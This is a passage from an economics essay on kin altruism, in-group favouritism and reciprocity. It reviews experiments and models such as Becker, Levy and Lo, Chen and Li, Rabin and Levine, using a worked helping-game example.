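where a now stands for the family's actions, B may differ between children, and A must be the same for all of them. If free time makes every dollar more enjoyable to Tom than to Ann, perhaps because he can travel, he can be idle in order to attract a larger gift. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) relaxes the condition somewhat, at the price of further assumptions about how the head trades one child's utility against another's. Bergstrom also cites failures when children choose between spending now and later, and when the family faces an all-or-nothing decision such as whether to move. A son who expects his parents to rescue him next year has little reason to save this year.

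Biologists had a similar argument in the 1970s. By Hamilton's rule, Tom should help Ann only if it costs him less than 5, but a parent equally related to both children gains whenever it costs Tom less than 10. Parent and child therefore disagree when the cost is between 5 and 10. Richard Alexander argued that selection would favour offspring who served the family's total reproduction. Richard Dawkins replied that, by Hamilton's rule, offspring should discount benefits to siblings. Alexander conceded the point but added that parents are bigger and stronger. According to Bergstrom, a later genetic model shows when each side is right. If the genes that govern behaviour in youth and in parenthood are usually inherited together, offspring tend to act in the parent's interest. If reproduction often separates those genes, some offspring can successfully "blackmail" their parents for more than is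 good for the family's reproduction.

### A dollar moved from child to parent

In Becker's model, the father divides the family's total income, so it does not matter to him who earned it. The model therefore predicts that if a dollar of income moves from a child to him, he will give that child a dollar more. Suppose Ann's income falls from 20 to 19 and his own rises from 160 to 161. The total is still 200 and he still wants Ann to spend 50, so he raises his gift to her from 30 to 31.

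This total combines two responses. The father's gift to Ann rises by 25 cents when he alone earns a dollar more, and by 75 cents when she alone earns a dollar less. If he put less weight on his children, the two amounts would change, but they would still add up to a dollar as long as he was giving her something.

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this on gifts between living parents and children in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey of families. They looked at parents who were giving money to a child. Their model included uncertainty and limits on borrowing, which help explain why a parent gives now instead of later, and their method allowed altruism to vary between parents. Moving a dollar from the child to the parents raised the parents' transfer by less than 13 cents.

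Putting a smaller weight on children does not fix the prediction, because the model predicts the full dollar for any positive weight. Something else in the model has to change. Parents may pay for visits and help, or they may enjoy the act of giving, which Simon and colleagues distinguish from pure altruism. They may not know what their children earn. Parents who do know may see that topping up a low income rewards idleness. Under the father's policy, Ann keeps only 25 cents of each extra dollar she earns, so he might do better to promise her a fixed allowance.

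The result is therefore strong evidence against Becker's household model of family finances, but weaker evidence against parents' concern for their children. A father who pays a fixed allowance out of love and one who pays it in exchange for Sunday visits could both produce the 13 cents. Distinguishing these motives requires a setting in which the giver can expect nothing back.

### What people will pay for a relative

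Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, measured in money the highest cost a subject would bear to give a relative a fixed benefit. An earlier experiment by Madsen and colleagues had paid subjects' relatives in proportion to how long the subject endured physical pain. Subjects held out longer for closer relatives, but the experiment could not measure this cutoff because cost and benefit rose together with time.

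The subjects were 256 people, 85 at MIT and 171 at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Each subject named the most they would pay for a particular person to receive $50, or 100 shekels (about $28) in Israel. The possible recipients were siblings, half-siblings, cousins, identical and non-identical twins, and a student picked at random by the computer. The computer drew a random price, and if it was below the stated maximum, the subject paid that price and the recipient got the money by post.

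Under this procedure, subjects do best by stating the most they would actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $25 for his brother to get $50, but says $35, may have to pay $30. If he says $15, he may miss a deal at $20 that he would have liked. Subjects also signed a promise not to ask for a share of the money, and Levy and Lo did not let the recipients take part as subjects, so that relatives could not trade favours within the experiment.

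The results come from the 151 subjects who passed two checks of understanding and attention. Average payments rose with relatedness, and the fit to Hamilton's rule across the groups of recipients had an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. The exception was identical twins, for whom subjects paid more than for anyone else but much less than the full $50 that the rule predicts.

An R² computed from a handful of averages leaves out most of the disagreement among people. Across individual answers, relatedness alone gives an R² of 0.313, and adding age, sex, years in the same home and whether the recipient was a favourite raises it only to 0.346. Levy and Lo's statement that relatedness explains almost all the variation is true only of the variation their regression explains, which leaves out about two thirds of the total.

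Payment as a share of the gift also rises more slowly with r than the rule predicts. If subjects followed the rule, the regression would have a slope of 1, but the estimated slope is 0.647, about eight standard errors lower. The table applies the fitted line to a gift of $50. The line is fitted to all the answers together, so the average for any one group may lie above or below it.

| Recipient | r | Maximum payment under Hamilton's rule | Payment on the fitted line |
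|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | $50.00 | $32.85 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | $25.00 | $16.70 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | $12.50 | $8.60 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | $6.25 | $4.50 |
| Random student | 0 | $0 | $0.50 |

The experiment thus supports a weight that rises with relatedness more strongly than a weight equal to relatedness. Differences in need might explain part of the gap. If a dollar meant more to these subjects, whose average age was 26, than to their relatives, every weight would shrink in proportion. Levy and Lo assumed that such differences would mostly cancel out, but they would not if students generally needed money more than their families did.

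They suggest two reasons for the low payments to identical twins. First, such twins are rare, at about 0.4% of births, so selection had few chances to shape behaviour towards them. Second, people feel their own pleasures and pains more keenly than anyone else's. The first reason is plausible, but it implies that selection fitted people's concern to the relatives they usually had, rather than giving them a general rule with r in it, which would be easiest to apply to an identical twin.

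Levy and Lo also asked what risk of death subjects would accept to save each recipient's life. Willingness again rose with relatedness, but the fitted line implies that a subject would accept a 34% chance of dying to save a random student. Levy and Lo say the answers were inflated because nobody had to act on them, which is a good reason to trust the payments more than these answers.

### Closeness, marriage and family pressure

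Siblings differ from cousins in much more than relatedness. Siblings usually grow up in the same home, are raised by the same parents and know each other better. A person who gave most to those he felt closest to, and never thought about descent, could therefore rank recipients in the same order as someone who weighted them by relatedness.

Levy and Lo had subjects with several siblings answer separately for their favourite and least favourite, and the estimates imply that the favourite was worth about $3.80 more out of $50. Both siblings have the same r, so a weight that depends on relatedness alone cannot explain the difference.

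Years in a shared home had no statistically significant effect. But siblings have usually lived together for years and cousins have not, so the effects of relatedness and shared residence are hard to separate. When Levy and Lo add the other variables, the slope on relatedness falls from 0.647 to 0.455 and is estimated much less precisely. The slope remains clearly above zero, so the measured differences in residence, age and favouritism do not account for the whole effect. Adopted siblings, or full siblings brought up apart, would allow a cleaner comparison, but the experiment included neither.

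Evolution could still play a role even if shared residence turned out to matter most. Levy and Lo note that living close together may serve as a sign of kinship, as may facial resemblance and smell. The utility function of the man who lends to anyone he grew up with would then need a term for housemates instead of relatives.

Marriage presents a similar problem. A wife or a brother-in-law normally has a relatedness of zero, so the kin term gives them no weight. Yet Becker meant his model of the household head to cover couples in which one spouse earns much more than the other. Helping a brother-in-law could still be worthwhile because the help reaches one's nieces and nephews, who have a relatedness of 1/4. If so, people should do less for a brother-in-law without children, and comparing the help given to brothers-in-law with and without children would test this.

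Comparing relatives with friends is the most direct way to measure what relatedness adds to affection. If people give more to a cousin than to a friend they feel equally close to, the difference is a kinship premium. Levy and Lo did not include friends and left a comparison between friends and strangers to later work, so their slope combines this premium with the effect of any closeness they did not measure.

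Relatives may also help each other because the rest of the family expects it. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* models groups whose members reward generosity towards their mutual kin, and finds that high levels of help can evolve even when r is small. In the helping game, a man refuses to lend to his cousin because he values the cousin's gain at only 1.25, and lending costs him 3. But his aunt, the cousin's mother, values her son's gain of 10 at 5, so she benefits from offering the lender a reward of 2.5, which cuts his net cost to 0.5. He also subtracts 0.625, a quarter of what his aunt pays, because she is his relative too. He still comes out ahead by 0.125, so he lends.

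Siblings can also go beyond the cutoff by agreement. *Extraordinary siblings* studies two brothers who each give a third more help than Hamilton's rule allows, provided the other does the same. Suppose each can give up 6 to provide the third with 10. A brother acting alone would lose 6 and count half of the third brother's 10 as a gain, so he would refuse. If both act, each counts half of the third brother's 20, subtracts his own 6 and half of the other's 6, and is better off by 1. An observer who inferred the weight from one brother's help would conclude that it was at least 0.6, although it is 0.5.

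In both cases the extra help comes from the family's arrangements, so raising the weight on relatives would be the wrong way to account for it. The signed promise in Levy and Lo's experiment kept givers from receiving a share of the money, but they could still receive gratitude or a mother's approval. Repeating the experiment with gifts that nobody could trace to the giver would remove those rewards, and whatever people still paid would measure the weight they put on the relative.

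## The weight on members of one's own group

People also favour those who share their village, religion or old university, most of whom are no more closely related to them than strangers are. A group term in the utility function therefore depends on membership, whatever the relatedness. It puts one weight on an insider's payoff and another on an outsider's:

utility = own payoff + α_in × insiders' payoffs + α_out × outsiders' payoffs

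In the helping game, a person lends whenever the weight they place on their partner is above 0.3. Someone who places a weight of 0.35 on insiders and 0.10 on outsiders therefore lends to insiders but not to outsiders.

Suppose this person is an employer with one vacancy and two applicants, an insider and an outsider. The job is worth J to whoever gets it, but the outsider would do it better, so hiring the insider costs the employer 20 in profit. Hiring the insider is worth 0.35J − 20 to him, and hiring the outsider is worth 0.10J. He therefore hires the insider when 0.25J exceeds 20, or when J is above 80. If J is 100, he gives up 20 in profit to move a benefit of 100 from one applicant to the other, and the three together are 20 worse off.

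A selfish employer would hire the outsider, and so would one who put 0.35 on both applicants. The favouritism comes from the gap between the two weights, and whether the employer helps someone depends on how much weight he puts on that person. An economist who adds the group term to explain why insiders lend each other tools must therefore also expect discrimination in hiring. If the employer's weight on insiders fell to 0.10, he would hire fairly but stop lending tools. If his weight on outsiders rose to 0.35, he would hire fairly and lend to everyone.

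### Caring about insiders and meeting them

Jaffe's function has no weight on members of one's own group. Jaffe covers group members under assortment, which he introduces as the attraction between similar organisms, or "love for things similar to oneself". He then measures assortment with a ratio of covariances, which shows how much more help a helper's partners give than a refuser's partners do. Liking similar company is different from actually having it, and neither is a weight on anyone's payoff. For example, a stamp collector may enjoy the company of other collectors and meet hardly anyone else, yet refuse to lend them anything.

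Biologists also speak of selection between groups, which is easy to confuse with both. Imagine two large villages of equal size whose inhabitants deal only with fellow villagers. In the upper village 80% of people help everyone they deal with, and in the lower village 20% do. With b = 10 and c = 3, helpers in the upper village average 5 and refusers 8, while helpers in the lower village average −1 and refusers 2. Refusers are ahead by 3 in each village, but across both villages helpers average 3.8 and refusers 3.2, because most helpers live where help is common.

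A biologist might call this group selection, since the upper village averages 5.6 per person and the lower village 1.4, or might call it assortment. A helper's partner is a helper 68% of the time, while a refuser's partner is a helper 32% of the time. The difference of 0.36 is above the 0.3 that helping needs in order to spread. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, and neither requires helpers to prefer their own group, because these helpers would lend just as readily to a visitor from the other village.

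Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated how assortment could produce concern for others. Their agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 sites, 40% of them empty, and play a prisoner's dilemma with everyone on the eight surrounding sites. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.1 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent then chooses the action that gives the highest utility against what its neighbours have just done, where

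utility = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × neighbours' average payoff

and ρ is the agent's inherited "friendliness". In every period each agent has a 5% chance of dying, and the survivors fill the gaps with offspring in proportion to their material payoffs. Friendliness mutates in 5% of births. Four times out of five the mutation makes the child less friendly than its parent, so random drift can't explain a rise in friendliness.

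All agents started out selfish. They stayed that way when offspring settled on random empty sites, but when offspring settled on the nearest empty site, friendliness and cooperation spread within a few generations after a long period of little change. With these payoffs, an agent whose ρ is above 0.476 always cooperates, and one whose ρ is between 0.048 and 0.476 cooperates if enough neighbours did last time. A single unconditional cooperator born among agents in the middle range can therefore lead a whole neighbourhood to cooperate. Its offspring settle nearby, so the benefits go mostly to other friendly agents.

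Grund and colleagues say this result does not need genetic favouritism. Their agents cannot recognise relatives, but many neighbours are relatives because agents are born close to home, so the model is fairly similar to Hamilton's. The cascade also depends on the payoffs. An agent that cooperates gives up 0.1 if the neighbour cooperates and 1 if the neighbour defects, which is a form of synergy. In the helping game, an agent that lends gives up 3 in either case, so the two thresholds coincide, nobody is a conditional cooperator and no cascade can start.

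The simulation also assumes the form of the utility function, and only the weight in it evolves. *Economics 2.0* (Helbing 2013) nevertheless treats the simulation as a foundation for a new branch of economics. The agents belong to no groups, unlike those in island models with migration and war, and they put the same weight on all their neighbours. The simulation could therefore explain why people care about whoever lives nearby, but not why an employer choosing between two applicants from the same street would prefer the one from the employer's own group.

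### Estimating the two weights

To measure a group preference, an experimenter has to vary the partner's group and hold everything else constant. Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, did this with 566 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, subjects chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and their choices determined their group. They then chatted online with their own group to work out who had painted two more pictures, and divided tokens between pairs of other people. When a pair included one member of their own group and one of the other group, subjects gave their own member more, by 32% to 38% of the tokens being divided.

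The subjects then played a selection from 24 two-person games for money, with anonymous partners and no feedback until the end. In each game they stated what they would do with an insider and with an outsider. Control subjects played the games without being divided into groups.

Chen and Li fitted a utility function of the form w × partner's payoff + (1 − w) × own payoff, in which w depends on the partner's group and on which of the two has the higher payoff. Dividing w by 1 − w gives the weight α used in the helping game.

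| Partner | w when ahead | α when ahead | w when behind | α when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.474 | 0.90 | −0.008 | −0.01 |
| No groups (control) | 0.427 | 0.75 | −0.049 | −0.05 |
| Outsider | 0.323 | 0.48 | −0.112 | −0.10 |

A subject who was ahead would thus give up 90 cents for an insider to get a dollar, but 48 cents for an outsider. A subject who was behind put no detectable weight on an insider's payoff, but would pay about 10 cents to take a dollar from an outsider.

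The control group shows that much of the gap comes from treating outsiders worse. When subjects were ahead, dividing them into groups raised w by 0.047 for insiders and lowered it by 0.104 for outsiders. Subjects paired with insiders also earned only slightly more than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance, while those paired with outsiders earned less.

Because the weights depend on who is ahead, they change the helping game in a way that two fixed weights do not. If the partner lends, refusing would put a player ahead by 10 to −3, where he cares about the partner's loss, so he prefers to lend. If the partner refuses, lending would leave him behind, so he refuses too. This is true with both insiders and outsiders, but he must be more confident that an outsider will lend. With these estimates, he lends to an insider if he thinks the chance that the insider will lend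 is at least about 50%, and to an outsider only if he thinks it is at least about 79%. Two people with identical weights could therefore treat outsiders quite differently because one of them was more trusting.

### Identity as a separate source of utility

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton brought groups into utility differently, through a person's identity, or self-image. In *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000), utility depends on this identity as well as on the person's own actions and other people's actions. Identity depends on which social categories the person belongs to, how well the person fits the ideal for those categories, and whether everyone follows the rules of behaviour attached to them. Graduates who donate to their own university are one example, since a donor who cared only about the good done would look for the institution where a dollar achieves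 most.

Their basic model has a group called the Greens, who are supposed to engage in Activity One. Suppose one Green would gain 10 units of utility from enjoying Activity Two. Choosing it would lower her utility by 4, because she would no longer feel like a true Green, and would lower another Green's by 5, because her behaviour threatens his identity too. He can restore his identity by retaliating, which lowers his utility by 2 and hers by 8. He would retaliate, since he would recover 5 and lose only 2. She foresees this and conforms, because Activity Two would leave her with 10 − 4 − 8 = −2.

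Nobody in this example puts a weight on anyone else's payoff, and the threat comes from an insider. Identity utility can therefore predict harsher treatment of insiders who break a rule, while a high weight on insiders' payoffs predicts leniency. Experiments have found both. Chen and Li found that their subjects were 13 percentage points less likely to punish an insider than an outsider for a selfish move. But they also cite bargaining experiments by Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby in which people punished unfair offers from insiders more than those from outsiders.

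The two specifications also give different results for the employer. If hiring an outsider hurts his self-image by 25, he hires the insider and gives up the 20 in profit whether the job is worth 30 or 300 to the applicants. With group weights, he hires the insider only when the job is worth more than 80. Researchers could distinguish the two specifications by checking whether favouritism increases with the value of the job to the person who gets it.

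### How widespread favouritism is

A meta-analysis of experiments, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), found a small to medium tendency to give up more for insiders than for outsiders. In a more recent experiment, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) assigned 1,850 people to groups by how they answered a colour identification task and had them compete against an outsider for a bonus. The subjects then made 58 choices between an option that was best for themselves and one that gave them a little less but gave the other person more and raised the total.

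Facing an insider multiplied the odds of the generous choice by 4.57. Someone who is generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to insiders slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a lot. The competition for the bonus probably made the effect larger than a group label alone would have. Givers stayed ahead of recipients even when they were generous, so the experiment did not test how people choose when they are behind.

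Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found stronger favouritism in countries with less effective governments, as they had predicted, but also in more individualistic countries, where they had expected it to be weaker. They tested five national characteristics with only 20 countries, so these patterns are much less certain than the favouritism itself. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, which used real nations as the groups, reports that favouritism barely varied between countries.

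These averages hide large differences between people. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalyses data on 18,411 people in 42 societies and finds that 48% cooperated most with their compatriots, 20% did not discriminate, and 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers. Noisy answers may explain why some people fell into the last group, but probably not why a third of the sample did. *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences* (Kranton and Sanders, 2017) suggests that bias may depend more on a person's own propensity than on the history or nature of the division between groups. A model that gives everyone the average pair of weights would therefore predict mild favouritism in all employers, when some may discriminate heavily and others not at all.

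### Coin tosses, overlapping groups and hostility

People favour members of their own group even when the group is assigned by chance, which suggests that the preference does not depend on shared ancestry, shared tastes or past favours. In two of Chen and Li's treatments, subjects drew an envelope that put them in the Maize or the Blue group. They behaved no differently from subjects grouped by taste in painting. Removing the online chat changed behaviour in only one of the 24 games, although subjects who had chatted said they felt more attached to their group.

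A random label contains no information about relatedness or about who tends to help, so people who favour others with the same label must be treating it as a sign of something else. Labels don't always have an effect, and Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found no difference in cooperation between insiders and outsiders in prisoner's dilemmas when the groups were minimal. Outside the laboratory, people also know more about each other than a colour. The experiments show that a trivial label can be enough to create a gap between the weights on insiders and outsiders, but not how large the gap is between, say, two religions.

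People also belong to several groups at once. If the employer is a Catholic engineer and the applicants are a Catholic lawyer and a Protestant engineer, the formula doesn't determine whom the employer favors until the analyst specifies which group counts. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that the situation may determine which category is most salient. This is plausible, but it predicts the employer's choice only if the analyst can identify the salient category before seeing who is hired. Otherwise the analyst can explain any choice by saying that the group the employer shares with the hired applicant was the salient one.

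The weight could rise with similarity instead of strictly dividing people into insiders and outsiders. Clemens, Orifici and colleagues, in *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, found that generosity towards foreigners varied with the pair of nations involved, which a single weight for all foreigners would not capture. According to the University of Cologne, people were more generous towards foreigners they saw as similar to themselves.

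A negative weight on outsiders makes a bigger difference than a low positive one. With a weight of 0.10 and no insider available, the employer would hire an outsider for a job worth 100 to the outsider, even if it cost him up to 10 in profit. With a weight of −0.10, he would leave the job empty unless the outsider brought in more than 10 in profit. Comparing insiders only with outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, because insider and outsider weights of 0.35 and 0.10 have the same gap as weights of 0.15 and −0.10.

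In the Michigan data, the weight on outsiders was negative only when the subject was behind. Hostility may also depend on circumstances outside the game. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, by Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, reports five studies with 1,121 people that tested whether helping one's own group goes together with harming others. The Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025) reports that attitudes to other groups depended on how threatening people found them. If so, the weight on outsiders is partly a response to the situation, and an estimate made in peacetime may not predict behaviour in a conflict.

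### Whether insiders are only expected to pay back

The main alternative to a group preference is that people help insiders because they expect something in return. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues argued that people expect a favour to one member of their group to be returned by another. A selfish man who believed this would lend to insiders to protect his reputation, and his choices would look like those of someone who gave insiders' benefits a weight of 0.35. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, reviewed experiments with economic games and concluded that it was unclear how much of the favouritism came from preferences and how much from beliefs.

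Hiding the giver's group from the recipient lets us distinguish the two explanations. People who care about members of their own group should give them just as much as before, while people who want credit within the group should give less, because recipients won't recognize them as fellow members and so can't give them that credit.

*Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008) tested this in a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the recipient has no say. The results supported the expected-returns account, which predicts that givers will favour their own group when each person knows the other's group, but not when only the giver knows. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment by Nobuhito Jin and Yamagishi, people similarly cooperated with members of their own group about as rarely as with outsiders when the partner did not know that they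 shared a group.

A fixed weight on insiders does not easily explain these results, but neither does ordinary self-interest, because an anonymous game played once offers no future return even if both people know each other's group. Yamagishi argues that people carry over a rule of thumb from daily life, where reputation matters. An economist could describe that rule as a mistaken belief about future returns, or as a preference for helping insiders who know that one belongs. Both descriptions predict the same choices in an anonymous game. The predictions differ if people learn from experience that they get nothing back, because a mistaken belief should then fade.

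Favouritism towards one's own group depends on what people expect their partner to do, as well as on hopes of a later reward. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa et al., 2026), 287 people in Japan chose between a safe 100 yen and an option that paid 200 yen if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. When the partner was an insider, 78% chose the cooperative option, compared with 71% for a stranger of unknown group and 66% for an outsider. Those who expected more cooperation from insiders were far more likely to favour them, but how much they valued each person's payoff, measured separately, did not predict favouritism.

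The subjects stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice. Preferences would also change few decisions in this game. A selfish player should cooperate if the chance that the partner will do so is above 50%. A weight of 0.10 lowers that threshold to 45% and a weight of 0.35 to 37%, so the weight matters only for people who put the chance between the lower threshold and 50%. The experiment is good evidence that expectations can produce favouritism without a group term, but weak evidence that people lack one.

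*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people favoured compatriots even when their choices were private, which is evidence against the view that they do so only for the sake of reputation. Reputation may still account for part of the favouritism seen in public, so an analyst who attributes all of it to a weight on insiders will probably overestimate that weight.

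## People who may return a favour

A woman may lend her neighbour a ladder because he owns a saw that she will want next month, or because he helped her move house last year and she wants to do something for him before he emigrates. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) use the economist Joel Sobel's terms for these motives. The first is instrumental reciprocity, which is helping in the expectation of a later return. The second is intrinsic reciprocity, which is wanting to reward kindness even when nothing will come back. Intrinsic reciprocity also includes wanting to punish unkindness without expecting any return.

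Jaffe's list includes people who may return a favour in future, which fits the neighbour with the saw but not the emigrant. Yet a selfish utility function already counts the benefit of the saw, as long as the analyst treats the situation as continuing past today. Explaining why someone helps the emigrant does require changing the utility function, but the new term has to refer to what he did last year, and Jaffe's list doesn't include past actions.

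### The helping game with a future

Suppose that after each weekend, the two neighbours in the helping game play again the next weekend with probability δ, and otherwise one of them moves away for good. Both are selfish and follow the same rule: lend at the first meeting, keep lending as long as the other does, and never lend again after a single refusal.

If both keep to the rule, each earns 7 at every meeting, and the expected total is

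7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ)

A neighbour who refuses this weekend gets 10, because the other still lends, and then 0 at every later meeting. Lending is at least as good if 7/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means that δ must be at least 0.3. With any cost and benefit, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or

δ ≥ c/b

The threat to stop lending is credible, because someone who expects the other to refuse does best by refusing too.

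An altruist in the one-shot game also needed a weight of 0.3 to lend. The two thresholds match because both lenders compare giving up 3 with a fraction of 10. For the altruist, that is the fraction he counts of the 10 that goes to somebody else. The selfish lender's loan keeps the other neighbour lending, which gives him a chance δ of receiving 10 himself at their next meeting.

The condition is stricter when favours do not arrive in pairs. If only one neighbour needs a tool each weekend, and it is equally likely to be either of them, a future weekend is worth 10 half the time and −3 the other half, or 3.5 on average. The expected number of future weekends is δ/(1 − δ), so lending is worthwhile if 3.5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which requires δ to be about 0.46 or more.

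Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two neighbours who never lend are also in equilibrium, however likely they are to meet again. Selfish players could also sustain many arrangements between never lending and full cooperation, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

Neighbours have no reason to lend if they know which meeting will be their last. If they know that they will meet exactly ten times, neither lends at the tenth meeting. Refusing at the ninth therefore does not lose either of them any later help, so neither lends then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first.

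### Replacing the future with a fixed weight

An analyst who sees the neighbours lend every weekend could give each of them a weight of 0.35 on the other's payoff instead of modelling their future meetings. This function fits the lending he has seen, since 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 is more than the 3 that the lender gives up.

Then one neighbour announces that he is leaving on Monday. The analyst still predicts that both will lend this weekend, because 3.5 exceeds 3. But if the neighbours lent only to be repaid, neither will lend.

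He makes the opposite mistake about expensive favours. If the probability of meeting again is 0.9, selfish neighbours can keep up an exchange of favours that cost as much as 9 and bring 10, but a weight of 0.35 predicts a refusal whenever the cost is above 3.5. He also expects a neighbour to go on lending to someone who refused last week, as his fixed weight takes no account of what the partner has done. No other fixed weight would solve these problems, because the selfish neighbours' behaviour depends on δ and on the history of the exchange. (Neighbours who meet often may of course care about each other as well, which makes the accounting harder.)

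### Three models of wanting to repay

Intrinsic reciprocity does belong in the utility function, as a weight that changes with the partner. Economists disagree about what changes it.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, makes the weight depend on intentions. A choice is kind if it gives the other person more than an equitable payoff, which lies halfway between the best and the worst that the chooser could have given without waste. Dividing the difference by the full range of payoffs that the chooser could have given the other makes kindness a pure number. If the partner lends in the helping game, a player can leave him with 7 by lending or −3 by refusing. The equitable payoff is 2, so lending has a kindness of (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5 and refusing has a kindness of −0.5. The numbers are the same if the partner refuses. Utility is then

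own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

A player who faces a kind partner gains utility by being kind, and one who faces an unkind partner gains utility by being unkind.

Whoever applies Rabin's model chooses the units of payoff. Suppose we divide all payoffs in the helping game by ten, so that lending costs 0.3 and brings the other 1. If both neighbours expect to lend, each gets 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.45 by lending and 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 by refusing, so both lend. If both expect to refuse, each gets −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 by refusing and −0.3 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.05 by lending, so both refuse. The same two people can therefore settle into mutual help or mutual refusal. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff cannot produce both outcomes, because an altruist with a weight above 0.3 lends whatever the partner does.

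With the original payoffs, mutual help breaks down, since lending yields 7.75 and refusing yields 10.25. Rabin intended the size of the stakes to matter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. He expects most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar and the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

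Because kindness depends on what else a person could have done, an act he could not avoid earns no gratitude. If the landlord takes the second neighbour's tool and hands it to the first, the second neighbour loses as much as if he had lent it. But in Rabin's model the second neighbour's kindness is zero, so the first neighbour does not lend his own tool in return.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, replaces intentions with character. Each person has a private level of altruism between −1 and 1, and the weight on a partner's payoff is

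(own altruism + λ × partner's altruism) / (1 + λ)

If λ is zero, the weight is fixed. If λ is positive, people care more about partners they believe to be altruistic. They infer a partner's altruism from what the partner does.

Levine used results from ultimatum games over $10 in four countries to show that λ cannot be zero. About 28% of proposers demanded around $5 for themselves, 52% around $6 and 20% around $7 or more. Responders accepted 65% of the largest demands. For the model to match this rate, members of the middle group must be indifferent between accepting $3 while the proposer keeps $7 and getting nothing. If λ were zero, they would put a fixed weight α on the proposer's payoff, so 3 + 7α = 0 and α is −3/7. But proposers with that weight would expect more utility from demanding $7 (3.71) than from the $6 they actually demanded (3.43). A positive λ can explain their choice, because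 a large demand suggests that the proposer is spiteful, and even a mildly spiteful responder may then reject it.

Levine went on to use λ = 0.45 and altruism of 0.29, −0.22 and −0.9 for the three groups. In the helping game, two members of the most altruistic group who recognised each other would each give the other a weight of 0.29, just too little to lend. Either of them would give someone they recognised from the most spiteful group a weight of about −0.08.

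These numbers imply a rather nasty population. A member of the middle group would pay about 22 cents to take a dollar from a stranger of average altruism, whereas subjects in Chen and Li's control group would give up 75 cents to give a partner a dollar when they were ahead of that partner. Levine estimated the negative values from a bargaining game in which people respond to demands, so they may partly measure annoyance at a low offer rather than a lasting trait.

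The third model, from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), starts from outcomes. The weight w on the partner's payoff depends on who is ahead, as in the function that Chen and Li later fitted, and falls by an amount θ if the partner has misbehaved. If θ were 0.2, for example, misbehaviour would cut the control subjects' w when ahead from 0.427 to 0.227, and so their α from 0.75 to 0.29. Someone who would be ahead of the partner whether or not they lent would then stop lending.

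The function has a term for bad behaviour but none for good behaviour. This fits what Charness and Rabin found in 29 games with 467 participants. In some of these games, one player passed up an alternative and the other then chose between two divisions of money. In comparison games, the second player faced the same choice, but the first had passed up something different or had no say. Second players were generally no more generous after a kind move than after no move. But they withdrew their generosity from people who had been unwilling to sacrifice anything themselves, and after a selfish move they more often chose a division that hurt the first player. Charness and Rabin therefore call it misleading to say, as Rabin's own 1993 article did, that people make helpful sacrifices in return for kindness.

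The models give different answers when a partner has had no free choice, or no choice yet.

| What the partner has done | Rabin | Levine | Charness and Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent a tool freely | Wish to help him | Weight rises if the loan suggests altruism | No change |
| Handed over a tool because he had to | No gratitude | No change, since it reveals nothing about him | No change |
| Been generous to others, with no chance yet to help | No gratitude | Weight rises | No change |
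| Refused to lend | Wish to hurt him | Weight falls if the refusal suggests spite | Weight falls if refusing counts as misbehaviour |

In the last entry, Charness and Rabin define misbehaviour only loosely in the simple function, with a fuller account in an appendix. An analyst using the simple function must therefore decide what counts as misbehaviour before seeing who was punished. Otherwise, the analyst can explain any punishment by saying that the partner misbehaved.

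If the evidence on kind moves holds generally, intrinsic reciprocity adds little concern for people who have helped and reduces concern for people who have behaved badly. It would then fit poorly with Jaffe's proposal, which adds reciprocators to the people whose benefits count.

### What separates the two motives

An experiment can remove the prospect of repayment by announcing which round is the last, hiding the helper's identity from the recipient, or choosing a partner who will never be able to respond. Someone who helps only to be repaid then stops, while someone who wants to reward kindness can still do so. None of these tests is enough to identify intrinsic reciprocity, because a plain altruist also helps under these conditions. The experimenter has to vary how kind the partner was earlier as well. If help in the last round rises with the partner's past kindness, a fixed weight on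 the partner's payoff cannot explain it.

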